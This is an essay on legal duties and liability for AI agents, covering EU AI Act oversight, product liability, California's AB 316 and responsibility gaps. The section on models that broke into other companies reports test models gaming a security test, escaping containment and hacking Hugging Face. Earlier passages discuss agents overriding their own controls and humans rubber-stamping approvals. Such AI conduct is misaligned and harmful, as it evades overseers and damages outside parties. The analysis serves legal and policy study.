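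Deployers have their own duties under Article 26. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. Anthropic's experiment suggests that training alone may not be enough. A well-trained employee who has approved fifty requests may still miss the next dangerous one, so the deployer also has to control how many requests each person receives.

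These duties do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, says that delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected.

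### Why use matters and not agency

A system counts as high-risk because of its purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two routes to that classification. One covers certain regulated products that need an independent safety assessment, and AI that serves as a safety component in them. The other covers the uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas that include employment, education, essential services and law enforcement. Neither route depends on whether the system is an agent.

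Adding a human approver does not change whether a system is high-risk either, because under the draft guidelines human involvement can't change the system's purpose, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains. Otherwise a company could avoid the duty to provide effective oversight by having somebody click "approve". Another firm, Arthur Cox, notes that the draft treats complex and agentic systems as a whole, so a provider could not easily avoid the rules by splitting a recruitment agent into several smaller ones.

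A program that ranks job applicants would therefore normally come under Article 14 even if it never contacts anyone, while the purchasing agent would not, although it can spend 48,000 euros in ten minutes. This difference is reasonable because an applicant can't choose the employer's software or set its limits, and an unfair rejection may violate the applicant's rights. The wholesaler chose its own agent and would probably bear the loss if it makes a mistake. But this reasoning is weaker when the agent's mistakes affect outsiders, as when the café's agent in Stockholm wrote to an authority under an employee's name.

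The duty may apply to general-purpose agents more often than to the purchasing agent. According to DLA Piper (2026), the draft guidelines effectively presume that a broadly marketed multi-purpose system has high-risk purposes unless the provider clearly and consistently excludes them. An agent advertised for "any office task, including recruitment" could be high-risk even if a company used it only to buy tape.

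Autonomy does matter elsewhere in the Act. The European Commission says a general-purpose model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when the Commission decides whether the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models that do have extra duties. An agent that deals with people must also meet transparency rules, which have applied since August 2026, even if it isn't high-risk.

### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

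The AI Act allows high-risk systems a great deal of autonomy if people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues, however, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, by which they mean systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints.

Mitchell and colleagues start from the fact that language models make mistakes and can respond differently to similar situations. A reader may notice a wrong sentence from a chatbot, but an agent may act on the same mistake and carry it into later steps. The more autonomy the agent has, the fewer chances people have to intervene. An agent that can write and run any code might also override the controls that people rely on to stop it. People who trust an unsafe system may give it more access, which makes these risks worse. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, such as getting more work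 done with less help, but think that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

The proposed ban would in principle allow the purchasing agent, even though nobody approved its orders. Because people decided which tools it has, the paper's scale classes it as a "multi-step agent", one level below full autonomy. Programming agents are harder to classify. The paper's table describes the highest level as a model that creates and runs new code, which many widely used products now do. If the ban depends on the phrase "beyond predefined constraints", it would not cover a programming agent confined to an isolated test computer, but it might cover the same agent with unrestricted access to a company's systems.

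Supporters of bounded autonomy would let an agent act alone within limits and keep people able to intervene. Anthropic argues that it is too early for regulators to mandate particular forms of interaction between people and agents. It says that requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that rules should focus on whether people can effectively monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from such rules, but the experiment with the dangerous commands supports its point about approval.

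Mitchell and colleagues do not demand approval of every action, so the two positions are compatible for most current products. They differ more on how much confidence to place in monitoring. Someone who can read an activity log and stop the agent has little control if the agent finishes before the log loads. The argument against full autonomy is most persuasive when an agent can change its own limits. If the purchasing agent could rewrite the software that holds its orders for approval, the approval step would protect the wholesaler only as long as the agent did not change it. A company can give an agent wide freedom to choose products and suppliers without giving it any access to that software.

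### Which systems would come under a duty of oversight?

If a legislature required human oversight for every "agent", the systems covered would depend on how it defined the word. The table's last column shows the AI Act's approach for comparison. The verdicts are judgements based on typical versions of each system.

| System | Perceive-and-act definition | Goal-based definition | Access-based definition | High-risk use under the AI Act |
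|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that reorders tape when stock is low | Yes | No | No | No |
| Program that only recommends purchases | Yes | Probably not | No | No |
| Purchasing agent | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
| Program that ranks job applicants for a recruiter | Yes | Probably not | No | Normally yes |
| Agent that screens applicants and emails rejections | Yes | Probably | Yes | Normally yes |

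If oversight rules defined an agent as anything that perceives and acts, companies would have to assign people to supervise even calculators and thermostats. That would take attention away from riskier systems that need it.

A goal-based definition would put the duty on systems that are hard to block, where a reliable way to stop them matters most, but companies would struggle to tell whether their software qualifies. An access-based definition is easier to apply, and its list of tools would also show which actions somebody should approve first. Neither definition would cover the program that ranks applicants, even if recruiters always followed its rankings.

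The AI Act's approach protects those applicants but leaves oversight of the purchasing agent to the wholesaler's judgement. A legislature could keep the rules for high-risk uses and add a narrower duty for any system with write access, such as providing a working stop control and keeping a record of the system's actions. If the duty also applied to software that makes no choices, it would cover the reorder script, and a buyer could spot the script's repeated orders by reading the record each morning.

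## Who is liable when an agent causes harm?

If nobody stops the purchasing agent in time, the wholesaler will probably owe the supplier 48,000 euros and will want to recover the money, perhaps from the firm that built the agent. The agent may also harm people who never dealt with it. Few legal systems have special rules for AI agents, so a claimant normally has to use one of the general routes to compensation. The route affects whom the claimant can sue and what they must prove.

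### Four routes to compensation

Suppose product 7741 is a flammable solvent. The warehouse staff, expecting packing tape, stack the boxes beside a heater without reading the labels. The solvent catches fire and burns a visiting courier. The best party for the courier to sue depends partly on how the law classifies the purchasing agent.

| Route | The agent resembles | What the courier must prove | Likely defendant |
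|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A tool | Somebody owed the courier a duty of care and broke it, which caused the injury | Whoever was careless, often the deployer |
| Product liability | A product | The agent was defective and the defect caused the injury | The firm that built the agent, and perhaps the model's developer |
| Liability for another's acts | An employee | The agent did something that would be wrongful if a person did it, in the course of the wholesaler's work | The deployer |
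| Strict liability for dangerous things | A dangerous animal | The agent was unusually dangerous and that danger caused the injury | Whoever kept or controlled it |

Negligence is the most common basis for liability. *AB 316* (Zohar, 2025), an analysis written for the California legislature, lists what a claimant must prove: a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and damage. To prove causation, the claimant must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach and was a foreseeable result of it. The courier has a strong case against the wholesaler, whose staff ignored the warning labels. The case against the firm that built the agent is harder to prove, because the courier has to show what a careful developer would have done differently.

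One test of care, from a 1947 opinion by the US judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the firm could spend 20,000 euros a year on a check for hazardous products that a customer has never bought before. Each of its 1,000 customers has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that costs 500,000 euros. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.0001 × 500,000 = 50,000 euros a year, so leaving out the check would be careless. A single wholesaler that paid the same 20,000 euros for its own check would prevent only 50 euros of expected harm a year.

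Product liability does not depend on carelessness. The solvent was correctly labelled and probably not defective, so the courier would have to argue that the purchasing agent was defective. US courts have not yet settled how far they will treat software as a product, though the EU has settled the question by legislation.

An employer is usually liable when an employee carelessly injures somebody in the course of the job, even if the employer chose and supervised the employee well. If courts treated the purchasing agent like an employee, the wholesaler could not defend itself by showing that it had set the agent up carefully. But this kind of liability depends on somebody else having committed a wrong, and software is not a person who can commit one. Employers can also escape liability for acts outside the employee's duties. In *AB 316* (2025), another analysis for the California legislature,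 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asks whether the owners of "rogue AI" will try a similar argument.

Strict liability, which requires no fault, applies to dangerous animals and abnormally dangerous activities, and ordering packing supplies is unlikely to qualify. But some lawyers think the rules for animals could serve as a model for AI in general. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, who draw on medieval English law about dogs, foxes and wolves. They would classify an AI system by how risky it is and whether a person or organisation can answer for it. They compare a city's chatbot that gives bad business advice to a Pomeranian, whose owner pays for its mistakes. A driverless car is like a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner.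 An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and modified is like a fox, because no single organisation maintains every version, and a dangerous system that nobody controls is like a wolf.

In a comparison with dogs, the purchasing agent would be like a Pomeranian, and the wholesaler would be like the person holding its leash. The comparison is less helpful for dividing a loss between the wholesaler and the firm that built the agent, because a developer can change how an agent behaves with an update, while a breeder has little influence over a dog after selling it.

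### Harm without intent

Some claims depend on what the defendant knew or intended. A US politician who sues a newspaper over a false story must prove that the newspaper knew the story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a chatbot invents the story, perhaps nobody had that state of mind. The Assembly committee sees the same difficulty with fraud and discrimination claims and refers readers to the 2024 essay by Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin.

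Ayres and Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents that lack intentions. They argue that if liability required an intention, companies could avoid it by using software to do what people used to do. They instead propose objective standards, which already apply to people in many situations. Courts can require reasonable care, presume that people intend the foreseeable consequences of their actions, or impose liability without fault. If a program's behaviour doesn't meet the standard, the people and organisations that design, deploy and use it are liable.

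Ayres and Balkin use defamation to explain why they think little would be lost. Courts consider what a journalist knew because people might otherwise be too afraid of lawsuits to discuss public affairs. A program has no such fear and no freedom of its own to protect, so Ayres and Balkin compare a chatbot that invents a story to a defectively designed product rather than to a careless journalist.

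The objective standard would help the courier, because a reasonable buyer who wanted tape and received a confirmation for solvent would have stopped. The agent's second order was therefore unreasonable, whatever was going on inside the model. But the standard doesn't determine how the wholesaler, the builder and the model's developer should share the cost. A human buyer may also be the wrong comparison, because a court could reasonably expect more from software that can check a thousand safety sheets in a minute.

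### A chatbot that only spoke

A deployer can be liable for a system even if the system has no write access. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for a chatbot that only answered questions. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt was looking for a flight to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website wrote that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that stated the opposite. Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied in time, but the airline refused the reduction. One of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

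The tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia, treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an inaccurate or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot wrote. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He reasoned that the chatbot was just part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another.

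Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02. The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. But the reasoning would apply to almost any company whose customers use its software. Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot was autonomous or pursued goals. Moffatt, not the chatbot, bought the tickets, and the airline was still liable because it had supplied the wrong information.

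### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has written a similar principle into its civil code. Under AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) records final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

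The law removes only one defence. A defendant can still present evidence that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. Claimants must still prove every element of their claim, as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) points out.

Zohar explains the law with an imaginary company, XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for driverless cars. To save money, XYZ skips recommended safety steps and does not adequately test how the software responds to construction zones. A car using the software comes to an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can prove negligence because XYZ owed the public a reasonably safe product, a reasonable company would have tested for road closures, and the injury was a foreseeable result of failing to test for them.

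XYZ might argue that the carmaker should have installed a manual override. Zohar writes that this could reduce what the pedestrian recovers from XYZ in proportion to the carmaker's share of the fault. If damages for pain and suffering were $100,000 and the carmaker were 30% at fault, XYZ would owe $70,000 of that. For medical bills and lost wages, California law generally lets the pedestrian collect the full amount from either company. But XYZ cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause.

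XYZ would probably have lost anyway, because it so obviously failed to test the software. The case is harder if XYZ tests thoroughly and the software still does something no engineer predicted. The bill's final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability, although Zohar writes that the bill seeks to stop defendants from arguing that the AI acted unforeseeably. XYZ may therefore be unable to argue that the AI acted by itself, but still be free to argue that it took every reasonable precaution and nobody could have expected what happened. Courts will have to decide how far these two arguments differ.

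TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability. An earlier version did not mention the other defences, and TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce warned that courts might exclude all evidence of how an AI system had behaved. The Senate added the list of permitted evidence in September 2025, which answers most of this objection. If anything, the law now does very little. Zohar calls it "largely preemptive" because no court had tested the autonomy defence, and the Assembly committee doubted that the defence would have succeeded.

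The law may still matter in settlement talks, where even a weak defence can delay payment. It also covers every company in the chain. If the fire had happened in California, the wholesaler, the builder and the model's developer could not defend themselves against the courier's claim by saying that the purchasing agent chose the solvent on its own, though each could still blame the other two.

### When the supplier becomes the employer's agent

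A claimant may prefer to sue the company that supplies an AI system to many deployers instead of suing each deployer. LCW's *AB 316 Defendant in a Civil Lawsuit Cannot Shift Liability to AI* notes that employers may be liable if an AI tool discriminates against job applicants. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, raises the question of whether the supplier of such a tool can be liable as well.

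Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening software from Workday, and was rejected every time. He alleges that the software discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday argued that employment discrimination laws did not apply to it because it was not the employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let much of the case continue, because those laws also cover an employer's agents and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had let Workday decide which applicants to reject, which is traditionally the employer's job. A company that sells an employer a spreadsheet would not be its agent in this way, because the employer would still sort the applicants itself.

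The legal agent in this theory is the company Workday, not its software, so the ruling avoids the problem that software cannot be an employee. The ruling also covers a system that only scores or filters applications, as long as employers let it do work that a recruiter would otherwise have done. The theory might also apply to the wholesaler's purchasing agent if the firm that built it ran it as a service and in effect acted as the wholesaler's buyer.

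In May 2025, Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. The case could become very large, because one supplier's software may have screened applications for thousands of employers. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

The EU has done more than California to help people injured by software. The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (2024), or the Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, as EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* records. It applies only to products that reach the market or enter service after that date, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. A purchasing agent already on sale by then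 would normally stay under the old rules, but an update that substantially modifies it can make it count as a new product.

The directive defines software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's computer or in the cloud. This includes AI systems, and their developers count as manufacturers. A company also counts as a manufacturer if it sells someone else's agent under its own name or develops an agent for its own use. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially, but a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects. If both the agent and the model inside it are defective, an injured person can claim the full amount from either manufacturer.

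A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Safety is different from usefulness, so an agent that keeps buying the wrong tape is not dangerous just because it is a poor product. An agent that brings flammable liquids into a warehouse without warning anyone might be both. Courts must also consider the effect of a product's ability to learn. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. This rule is stronger than California's because it covers the unexpected behaviour itself, not only its use as an excuse.

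The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. This could be very difficult for the courier, who has never seen the agent's code. The directive therefore eases the burden in several ways:

- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim looks plausible, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.
- It must also presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage.
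- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the courier only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The courier doesn't have to explain how the AI system works.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also escape liability by proving that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may remove this defence for some products. The defence could become important for developers of language models, whose failures are often hard to predict. But the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the company had it. The café in Stockholm made runaway orders public knowledge, so the purchasing agent's builder would probably struggle to use this defence.

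The firm that built the agent also couldn't reduce what it owes the courier by blaming the staff who stacked the boxes beside a heater. Under the directive, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. But the firm would argue that the agent did not cause the fire. The solvent was safe until people ignored its label, and a court might well find the wrong product code too remote a cause of the courier's burns.

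### Which losses the directive covers

The directive protects only human beings, and only against certain kinds of damage. The next table assumes that a defective agent caused each loss.

| Loss | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The wholesaler's 48,000 euros | No | The claimant is a company, and the loss is purely financial |
| The courier's treatment, lost income and burned coat | Yes | Personal injury and private property |
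| The wholesaler's burned shelves | No | The claimant is a company, and the property is used only for business |
| A family's photos, deleted by a home assistant | Yes, unless the family can restore them at no cost | Data that is not used for professional purposes |
| A self-employed designer's deleted client files | No | Data used for professional purposes |
| A shopper's money, spent by an agent on unwanted eggs | No | Purely financial loss |
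| A job applicant's unfair rejection | No | Discrimination does not trigger liability by itself |

The directive therefore does not cover many of the harms that agents are likely to cause. Agents mostly send messages, change records and spend money, so their mistakes will often be financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) emphasises this limit for companies that sell agents under their own brand, and reports that JPMorgan leaves the customer to bear any losses an AI agent causes.

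The wholesaler's best chance of recovering its 48,000 euros is its contract with the firm that built the agent. If the firm promised that the agent would buy only products on a list, it has broken that promise. But software contracts often limit what the supplier must pay. If this one capped liability at one year's fees, 6,000 euros, the wholesaler would still lose 42,000. The directive bans contract terms that limit liability to injured people, so the clause would not affect the courier.

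The wholesaler probably has no contract with the model's developer. It could sue for negligence, but many countries restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, partly because one mistake can cause losses for an unlimited number of people. Moffatt recovered a financial loss because negligent misrepresentation is an exception for people who reasonably rely on a statement. The wholesaler would need a similar exception and would also have to explain why it had set no limit on the total.

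In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to win claims based on fault under national law. Courts could have presumed, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output, and could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. The proposal was not limited to physical injury, so it could have helped the rejected job applicant. It would have done little for the wholesaler's claim against the firm that built its agent, because it did not cover breach of contract. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

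### Models that broke into other companies

In the summer of 2026, AI models harmed outsiders before anyone had deployed them. OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* that OpenAI acknowledged an "unprecedented cyber incident". Farrar writes that the agents were trying to cheat on a security test. Models from Anthropic also escaped their test environments and breached other organisations, according to Stan (2026) in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*.

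These cases are simpler to investigate than the wholesaler's because they don't involve a long chain of companies. OpenAI developed the models, set up the tests and ran them, so it was the developer, the deployer and the user. But Stan writes that nobody is quite sure who is liable when an agent hacks a company without any human telling it to.

Laws against hacking usually require intent. If someone at OpenAI had chosen to enter Hugging Face's systems, both that person and OpenAI could have been liable. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, believes OpenAI had "no malicious intent". This makes it difficult to bring a claim based on intent, unless a court follows Ayres and Balkin and presumes that OpenAI intended the foreseeable consequences of its tests.

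Negligence looks more promising, because it does not require malice. Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to outside companies and that its precautions were inadequate. OpenAI would struggle to argue that hacking was an unforeseeable result of a test of security skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) would also be relevant evidence, because it discusses how well the company's safeguards covered internal evaluations and sets out plans for better security and monitoring. A court would ask whether a reasonable company would have taken those measures sooner, although improving precautions after an accident does not prove that the earlier ones were careless.

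OpenAI says its system carried out the hack on its own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. That may be accurate, but under California's AB 316 it would not be a defence in a civil case. The law applies to anyone who developed or used the models, and OpenAI did both. OpenAI could still argue that Hugging Face's own security was partly to blame, or that the break-in caused little measurable loss.

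The EU's Product Liability Directive would not help Hugging Face, because it compensates only individuals, not companies. Even an individual whose private files the models had destroyed might not be compensated, because a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service. That exemption may cover an unreleased model in a laboratory.

Hugging Face could also ask a court to treat such tests as an abnormally dangerous activity. If the court agreed, Hugging Face would not have to prove that OpenAI was careless. Blasting is a traditional example because it can injure people even when the workers are careful. Testing a model's ability to hack seems different if better containment would have prevented the break-in, since negligence law can deal with poor containment. The comparison with blasting is much more convincing if laboratories cannot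 reliably contain their strongest models even with great care.

Farrar presents the incident as a version of the "wolf" scenario, in which nobody controls a dangerous system. OpenAI did lose control for a time, but the models were clearly its own, so a pit bull that escaped from its owner's yard seems a better comparison. The rules for owners are enough to identify a defendant, and the dispute is about how much care the owner must take.

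### Should developers be liable for more?

The incidents revived the debate in Europe. The European Commission is looking into them, Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, and several members of the European Parliament think they revealed gaps in the law. In October, Socialist and Green members called for a new liability act. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants it to cover testing and development as well as finished products. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay.

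Supporters of more developer liability argue that developers know most about their models and can fix a fault for all customers at once. The check for hazardous products, for example, would be worthwhile for the firm with 1,000 customers but not for a single wholesaler. A developer that does not have to pay for accidents has less reason to build the check. The Senate Judiciary Committee makes this argument about liability in general, adding that immunity forces injured people to absorb losses they did not cause. Supporters also think it is fair for companies that profit from AI to bear its costs. In *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, Rossini (2026) finds essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of models.

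Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned that AB 316 would lead to "a flood of torts" and discourage investment. The Assembly committee replied that it was unclear why removing one theoretical defence would do so. The warning is more plausible for broader proposals, such as making each company in the chain liable for the full amount of any loss. A small developer might then have to pay for a large customer's mistake, and the committee accepts that such a rule could limit innovation.

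A developer also can't see or control everything a deployer does. The model's developer did not give the purchasing agent access to the ordering system or decide that a limit of 5,000 euros per order was enough. The wholesaler could have added a total budget in a few minutes. If the developer had to pay whenever a customer left out such a limit, customers would have less reason to set one, and the developer might raise its prices or refuse to let its model place orders. Rules that reduce compensation when the claimant was also at fault can preserve some of the customer's incentive to set a limit.

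Others think Europe already has enough law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the European Parliament, argues that the AI Act provides a full rulebook. Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the Commission, has also said the Act is sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents. But the Act mainly sets duties for companies and lets authorities fine those that break them. Fines go to the state, so they don't pay for the courier's treatment or the repair of a hacked company's systems. Someone who thinks the Act prevents harm well enough could still want a separate law to compensate people who are harmed anyway.

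Much of the disagreement is about who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, which varies from case to case. For the ten orders, it was probably the wholesaler. If a model update had made a thousand wholesalers' agents confuse the same two product codes, it would have been the developer. A rule that always put the loss on developers, or always on deployers, would therefore get one of these cases wrong.

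The argument for developer liability is strongest when a model escapes from a test and harms an outside company. That company has no contract with the laboratory, does not benefit from the test and cannot limit what the model does. Stanciuc reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The framework would apply to far fewer companies than the act the Socialists and Greens want. Liability would also depend on what a model can do, so a laboratory could not avoid it by arguing that a model under test was not yet a product or an agent.

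## Can responsibility fall on no one, or on the agent itself?

A court can order a company to pay for its agent's mistake even if nobody at the company did anything wrong. Blame is a separate matter, and some philosophers think that sometimes nobody is to blame for the mistakes of a machine that learns for itself.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this idea its name. The argument has four steps:

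1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, so whoever operates it can predict and control it. The operator is therefore responsible for normal use, and the maker for defects.
3. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
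4. For some of the harm such a machine causes, nobody is responsible, and blaming somebody anyway would be unjust.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system in an office tower that learns traffic patterns by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing them to miss an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the system has changed its own settings since installation. The failure isn't a defect in the usual sense either, because learning by trial and error involves making some errors.

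Matthias accepts that society can spread the cost of such accidents through insurance or taxes, as it does when an accident is nobody's fault. The gap therefore mainly concerns who can justly be blamed, though Matthias discusses legal liability alongside it.

The wholesaler's purchasing agent doesn't quite fit the third step, because its model's weights stay the same while it works. But the argument still applies if people can't predict or control what the agent does. Nobody wrote a rule for ordering product 7741, and the developer could not have found one by reading the weights. Matthias already described neural networks as black boxes that people can test only from the outside.

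### The choice to use an unpredictable machine

Someone who can't predict what a machine will do can still decide whether to switch it on. Suppose the wholesaler knows from its records that one restocking job in a thousand goes badly wrong. If it gives the agent 5,000 jobs a year, it should expect about five bad ones, although it can't tell which.

Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote as no help in deciding who is responsible, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that a particular lift will. That seems wrong. A driver who knows the brakes fail once in a thousand stops can't predict which stop it will be, but most people would blame the driver for taking the car out.

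Blycha and colleagues make the same point about the law. A harm is foreseeable if people could expect that kind of harm, even if they could not predict exactly how it would happen. An agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the risk that its deployer should have foreseen, and the deployer cannot use it as an excuse.

Matthias allows that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling unpredictable lifts without a proper warning, but thinks there may be no safer alternative. That may be true of sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor tower, but there are safer ways to order packing tape, such as having an employee or a simple script do it.

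This reply doesn't fully remove the gap. If the wholesaler had tested the agent, set a sensible budget and still suffered a freak failure, it would have taken a reasonable risk, and perhaps nobody would deserve blame. But the same is true when a careful driver's new tyre bursts, so the remaining gap is not unique to AI.

People can also accept responsibility in advance. In Matthias's account of ordinary machines, an operator who uses a machine as specified signals that they accept responsibility for the results. Similarly, the head of purchasing could agree to explain all the agent's orders to the board, and the wholesaler could agree to pay for them. They can make these promises without predicting the orders, just as an insurer can promise to pay for a fire without knowing where it will start.

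Such a promise settles who has to explain and who has to pay, but it can't make an innocent person guilty. If the agent failed in a way that nobody could reasonably have prevented, the head of purchasing would still owe the board an explanation, despite having done nothing wrong. The arrangement is fair only if the person who accepts responsibility also has the power to limit or stop the agent.

### Blame on the nearest person

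Organisations don't always give the person who takes the blame for a failure the power to prevent it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries less that nobody will take the blame for an automated system than that the wrong person will. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system's reputation.

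Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the operators wrongly concluded from the instrument they relied on that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Less than two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

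Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes. But the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the pipe where the accident began, and its designers had built a control room that hid information the operators needed. Elish sees the same danger in the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while driving itself. Uber employed a safety driver to watch the car and take over in an emergency, and that driver faced possible criminal charges when Elish wrote.

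The wholesaler could easily create a crumple zone of its own. Suppose it had required a buyer to approve each of the ten orders, and the buyer had clicked "approve" every time. The log would contain a human approval for every order, and the board might not investigate further. But most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so a buyer who misses a wrong product code among dozens of similar requests is behaving as people usually do. Whoever designed the approval step should have to explain why they expected it to work.

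Elish's concern is compatible with Matthias's. When nobody clearly deserves the blame, people may look for someone to blame anyway, and an operator or approver is easier to find than a designer at another company.

### Whom people blame in experiments

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested whom people hold responsible, using five online studies with 689 people in the UK and the US. Each participant read a short story in which a person and an AI both contribute to the hacking of hundreds of bank accounts. Participants then rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the losses would have been without that party.

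In the first study, 50 people read about a user who asks an AI to "generate money quickly". The AI works out for itself that it could hack a bank, and does so. On average, participants rated the AI's causal role at 80 and the user's at 42. The effect size, which is the average gap between a participant's two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those gaps, was 0.78.

The second study recruited 159 people and varied how much the AI decided. The third recruited 160 and swapped the roles of the human and the AI. The table gives the average ratings.

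| Story | Human as cause | AI as cause | Blame for human | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| Human asks AI for money; AI chooses hacking | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |
| AI tells human to hack the bank | 84 | 56 | 87 | 57 |
| AI asks human for money; human chooses hacking | 93 | 27 | 94 | 26 |

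When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. They blamed the AI more only if the crime was its own idea, and letting it choose its own goal as well made no significant difference. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows instructions as having little autonomy, whereas a human can refuse a criminal order.

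The fourth study, with 160 recruits, added the AI's developer, who had either ignored a test result that revealed the danger or skipped the tests. Participants saw the developer as about as much a cause as the user who ordered the hacking or the AI that chose it. In the story where the AI chose to hack, adding the developer lowered the user's ratings significantly but left the AI's largely unchanged. The user's ratings fell even though the new story added that the user had left the AI unsupervised.

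The last study, with another 160 recruits, divided the AI into a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. When hacking was the AI's idea, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78, the model 69 and the user 25. The user's rating was half what it had been in the second study, although the user had done the same thing.

These comparisons between studies are less reliable than those within a study because each study had different participants. Participants in the last study were about eight years older on average than those in the second. The paper's sample sizes also don't add up, but they are off by only a few people, which could hardly explain gaps this large.

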